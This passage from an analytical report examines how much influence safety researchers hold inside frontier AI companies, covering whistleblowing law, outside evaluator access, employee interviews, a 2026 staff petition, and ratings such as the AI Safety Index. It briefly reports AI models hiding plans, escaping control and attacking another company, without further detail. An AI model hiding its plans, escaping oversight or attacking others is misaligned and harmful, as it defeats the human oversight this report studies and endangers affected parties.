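The researcher would have been safer reporting the danger in writing, through the company's anonymous process or to the attorney general, without telling the evaluator. The law protects the researcher for telling the attorney general but not for telling the evaluator, even though the evaluator was the outsider best able to check the finding. It was there because it had the expertise to judge whether a model is hiding its plans, which the attorney general's staff may lack.

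Under OpenAI's pilot, a researcher could speak freely to Apollo only with the company's prior approval. A researcher who approached Apollo without approval would trigger a process that brought OpenAI into the conversation. Apollo could then try to reproduce the behaviour with its own tests and publish the result without relying on the researcher's word. If Apollo could not reproduce the behaviour and OpenAI refused to confirm the researcher's account, Apollo could report the refusal but not what the researcher had told it.

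## Interviews, surveys and ratings of safety work inside companies

Employees who fear speaking publicly will sometimes talk to an academic who promises not to use their real names. Several research groups interviewed technology workers this way in the early 2020s. Most of the interviewees worked on problems such as fairness and privacy, not on the dangers of advanced AI, but they depended on product managers and executives much as safety researchers do now.

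### What happened to people who raised concerns

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their employer's lawyers. Four of those who agreed did not allow recording.

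Interviewees said that product teams were usually friendly, but that trouble began when a recommendation threatened a launch date. One former ethics worker, identified in the paper as Morgan, said that sometimes no vice president would back the team if it meant getting in the way of someone's product. Without that backing, ethics workers couldn't require changes and often had no money to fix a faulty dataset, so they relied on persuasion and personal contacts.

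Reorganisations broke up those contacts. An intern's team had three bosses in three months, and he could not find out what earlier teams had tried. His job was to show that the company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing its product down. He never saw anyone find evidence strong enough to show this. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this problem, because the company could measure users' engagement precisely but could hardly measure the harm.

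The risk of objecting fell on individuals. A man the paper calls Dave started his company's work on AI ethics, but he left because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem just before or after a launch. He would then have had to blow the whistle with no protection. Interviewees also thought people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines.

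Some ethics workers got their way. Joining a project while engineers were still designing it helped, as did avoiding the word "ethics". One interviewee always told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. Her approach works for problems that customers would notice, but it is little use to a researcher who thinks the company shouldn't release the product at all.

These interviews show how influence disappears, but not how often. At most one in six of the people contacted took part. People with a grievance may have been keener to talk, and those under the strictest agreements could not. Ali and colleagues do cite one survey that bears on frequency, in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that the company did not carry out. That figure doesn't show what fraction of their recommendations went unimplemented.

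Two other studies support the same general picture. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed practitioners at major companies that develop or use AI. They described which organisational structures helped or hindered responsible AI work, what practitioners wanted instead, and what those changes would require. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) drew on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews with software engineers for *It's about power*. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even fairly powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, because they feared for their own position or because the company's incentives worked against them. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers needed collective power more than help in spotting problems.

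Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of safety researchers at the leading AI companies in 2025 or 2026. Such a study would be hard to do because the teams are small enough for a manager to recognise who gave an anonymous quotation. The recent evidence from staff therefore comes mostly from people who resigned, testified or signed something, and it reveals little about colleagues who were content or kept quiet.

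### Staff act together in 2026

Signing a petition is safer than objecting alone. By October 2026, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition for slower AI development. If a company fired three critics, it would remove everyone in a group of three but fewer than 1% of a group of 394.

Executives had already accepted part of this demand. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that all the frontier companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in August, after a series of security incidents involving AI models. OpenAI paused some of its work, while Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Neither company stopped developing new models.

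Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also joined public campaigns for stronger government oversight. International Business Times, citing Axios, links researchers' growing influence to OpenAI president Greg Brockman's decision to drop plans for another $25 million in political spending. It adds that some sought-after researchers get favourable terms for earning their shares and considerable freedom to discuss their work publicly. These terms are much better than the exit agreements OpenAI used until 2024, but companies offer them to the people they most fear losing.

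| What staff asked for | What companies did by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A slower pace for the most advanced AI | Endorsed a joint slowdown; OpenAI paused some work and shelved one launch |
| Independent evaluators inside the company | OpenAI and Anthropic began admitting them, with tighter limits at OpenAI than Altman had suggested |
| Clear rules on talking to outside safety groups | OpenAI had published no rule that settled the dispute over its three dismissals |
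| Less corporate opposition to regulation | Brockman dropped the planned $25 million |

It is hard to tell how much of this the staff achieved. OpenAI's models had just attacked another company, so executives had their own reasons to be careful. Some leaders also agreed with the petition. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Brockman's decision is better evidence of staff influence, because a model's escape gave him no obvious reason to spend less on politics.

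None of these concessions gave safety staff a vote on a release. The nearest thing to a formal collective right is the Class E stock that Anthropic issued to its employees in November, which covers only limited matters. Concessions that executives make under pressure can also lapse once the pressure eases. The petition's signatories would then have to organise again, perhaps after some of the most influential had moved to other companies.

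### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

Outside organisations try to compare companies' safety work without relying on whoever is willing to talk. The best-known comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June, and seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The overall score is the average of the six area grades, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

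Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Reviewers found that these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. They recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without executives' agreement.

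Governance and Accountability is the area most closely related to safety researchers' influence. It has four indicators: the company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, how good that policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator.

The institute scores the policy's quality on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, using international whistleblowing standards and some additions for AI. Anthropic's policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy scored as follows.

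| Group | Scores on each point | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who may use them | 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 0, 7 | 8.25 |
| Protection from retaliation | 10, 0, 10, 0, 9, 10, 10 | 7 |
| Investigations | 5, 0, 0, 10, 0 | 3 |
| Checks that the system works | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 |

The overall score is the average of the five groups:

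(8.25 + 7 + 3 + 0 + 10) / 5 = 5.65,

which the institute rounds to 5.7. Google scored 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4.

These gaps are too small to mean much. The institute gives Google a 9 for provisions specific to AI safety, although all four of Google's scores in that group are 10. An average of 10 would raise Google's total to about 5.8 and put it ahead of Anthropic. Google also earned many of its points by describing its policy in a private questionnaire, because it has not published the policy.

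The scores on individual items are more useful than the totals. One of Anthropic's zeros is for lacking a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, an item on which OpenAI and Google both scored 10. Such a channel matters most where founders run the company, because a complaint about a disputed release may well be about a founder. All nine companies scored zero for monitoring whether an employee suffers retaliation in the year after an investigation, and for tracking how well their systems work.

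The fourth indicator, safety culture, has no formula. Reviewers read a summary of each company's dismissals, resignations, leaks and use of non-disparagement agreements, and are meant to give events in the past two years double weight. The institute's idea of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its evidence includes no such survey from any company, though one would be cheap to run and would help fill the gap left by academic interviews.

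A company's conduct can differ greatly from its written policy, as it did at Meta. Meta's policy scored 4.7, not far behind the leaders, but the company was also enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a critical memoir. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Reviewers lowered Meta's grade because of this and other attempts to suppress dissent.

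The institute found no reports of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and its reviewers disagreed about whether to give the companies any credit for that. Employees there may have seen no retaliation, or may have been too afraid to report it. Grades also go out of date quickly. OpenAI received its C for governance before it dismissed the three safety researchers in the autumn.

The institute's own views affect a few of the indicators. Companies get credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reject that statement and still treat its safety team well. The outside experts can limit this effect by giving these indicators little weight.

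### Scoring what companies have promised

Two studies from 2025 used stricter scoring rules on narrower questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

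They also calculated the score of a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% on audits and 10% on risk thresholds, and another scores the reverse. Each averages 45%, but a company that copied both strengths would score 80%. Combining the real companies' best practices gave a score of 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the median was 20% and a company that copied the best practices would score 75%. Unsolved technical problems therefore can't explain the low governance scores, since other AI companies had already made the stronger commitments.

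Much of the gap concerns people who could resist a chief executive. Only Anthropic described an executive in charge of risk in any detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Policies often left it unclear who could veto a release. They also used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause, so safety researchers can't hold managers to taking those steps.

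Stelling and colleagues scored companies on what they had written, and acknowledge that the companies' practices may be better or worse. Anthropic's score of 34% predates February 2026, when the company removed the promised pause from its policy.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept eight promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024 on matters such as testing and security. The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a point wherever a company's own publications showed that it had done what it promised. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple 13%, and the average company 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 scored nothing, though some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

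One of the 30 questions is whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. Because the researchers excluded press reports and leaks, a company could earn that point by publishing a convincing account of its teams, and would keep it even if team members complained. OpenAI came first overall, although the evidence runs to the end of 2024, the year in which it disbanded both Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Most of the questions are about other things, so a high score is poor evidence of how safety researchers are faring.

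Interviews can reveal what ratings based on a company's publications would miss. Kahn's anonymous sources, for example, said that OpenAI's executives had refused computing power to the Superalignment team. But nobody interviewed similar teams at the other companies in the same way, so Kahn's account can't establish whether OpenAI treated its team worse than the others treated theirs.

### Counting papers, people and processors

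Counts of papers look more objective than grades. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman began a list of technical papers that might help prevent large-scale harm from AI, and the Future of Life Institute extended it.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
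| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's safety publication count was highest in 2024, when by one estimate nearly half of its AGI safety staff left. Researchers often publish months after they finish the work, and those who are about to leave have good reason to publish before they go. If a team loses influence, its publication count might therefore not fall for a year or more, and might rise at first.

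The list also leaves out work that a company keeps secret, some of which may be valuable, such as tests of how a model could help someone build a weapon. Each paper counts once, whether it took one person a month or 20 people a year. The total can also stay level while the research changes direction. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of more practical goals. The team gave scientific reasons, but the same shift could happen at a company that wanted its researchers to concentrate on improving products.

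Data on staff numbers are even scarcer. The institute asked all nine companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five returned the questionnaire, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". Z.ai described that team's work as immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around its safeguards. If such teams were counted, a company could raise its total by hiring people to protect its products. It could also do so by reclassifying existing staff. A company with 50 safety researchers that moved 100 content moderators into the same department could announce that its safety staff had tripled without starting any new research.

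OpenAI named its teams, including Preparedness, but did not give a count. It listed Johannes Heidecke as one of two people in charge. Heidecke left in July, and by August the status of Preparedness was in dispute.

Safety researchers need computing power more than any other resource, but no company appears to publish the share that goes to safety research, and none of these ratings compares companies on it. Even a published share would be misleading if much of the research mainly improved products.

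### Founder control and the grades

Five of the companies in the Index have a known distribution of power, and their scores seem to follow it.

| Company | Who held control in June 2026 | Governance grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders managed the company; a trust could elect most directors | B | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Altman managed the company; a nonprofit appointed the directors | C | 2.28 |
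| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose founders have extra votes | C− | 2.01 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | Musk | F | 0.65 |

The two companies that a single founder controls came last. Even if control made no difference, these two would take the bottom places one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two companies from five. Counting Google DeepMind as founder-controlled doesn't strengthen the evidence, because there are also ten ways to choose three from five. The result is weak evidence, but a ranking of only five companies couldn't provide anything stronger.

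Part of the pattern comes from how the grades are defined. Companies earn credit in the governance area for legal structures that restrain managers and shareholders, so a company whose founder faces no such restraint starts at a disadvantage. The five companies stay in the same order when governance is left out and the other five grades are averaged. Their histories could explain this order as well as founder control does. Anthropic and OpenAI began with a stated concern for safety and recruited people who shared it, while Meta began as a social network.

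Adding the other four companies would not settle the question. Three of them are Chinese, and reviewers had to judge them partly by what Chinese regulation requires. All four disclose little, so their low grades may be due more to secrecy than to neglect of safety.

Changes over time are more informative because they compare a company with itself. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Zuckerberg and Musk kept control throughout, so something else must have changed the grades. Meta had published a fuller safety framework. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but the company had also left the institute's questionnaire unanswered, after returning one for the winter edition.
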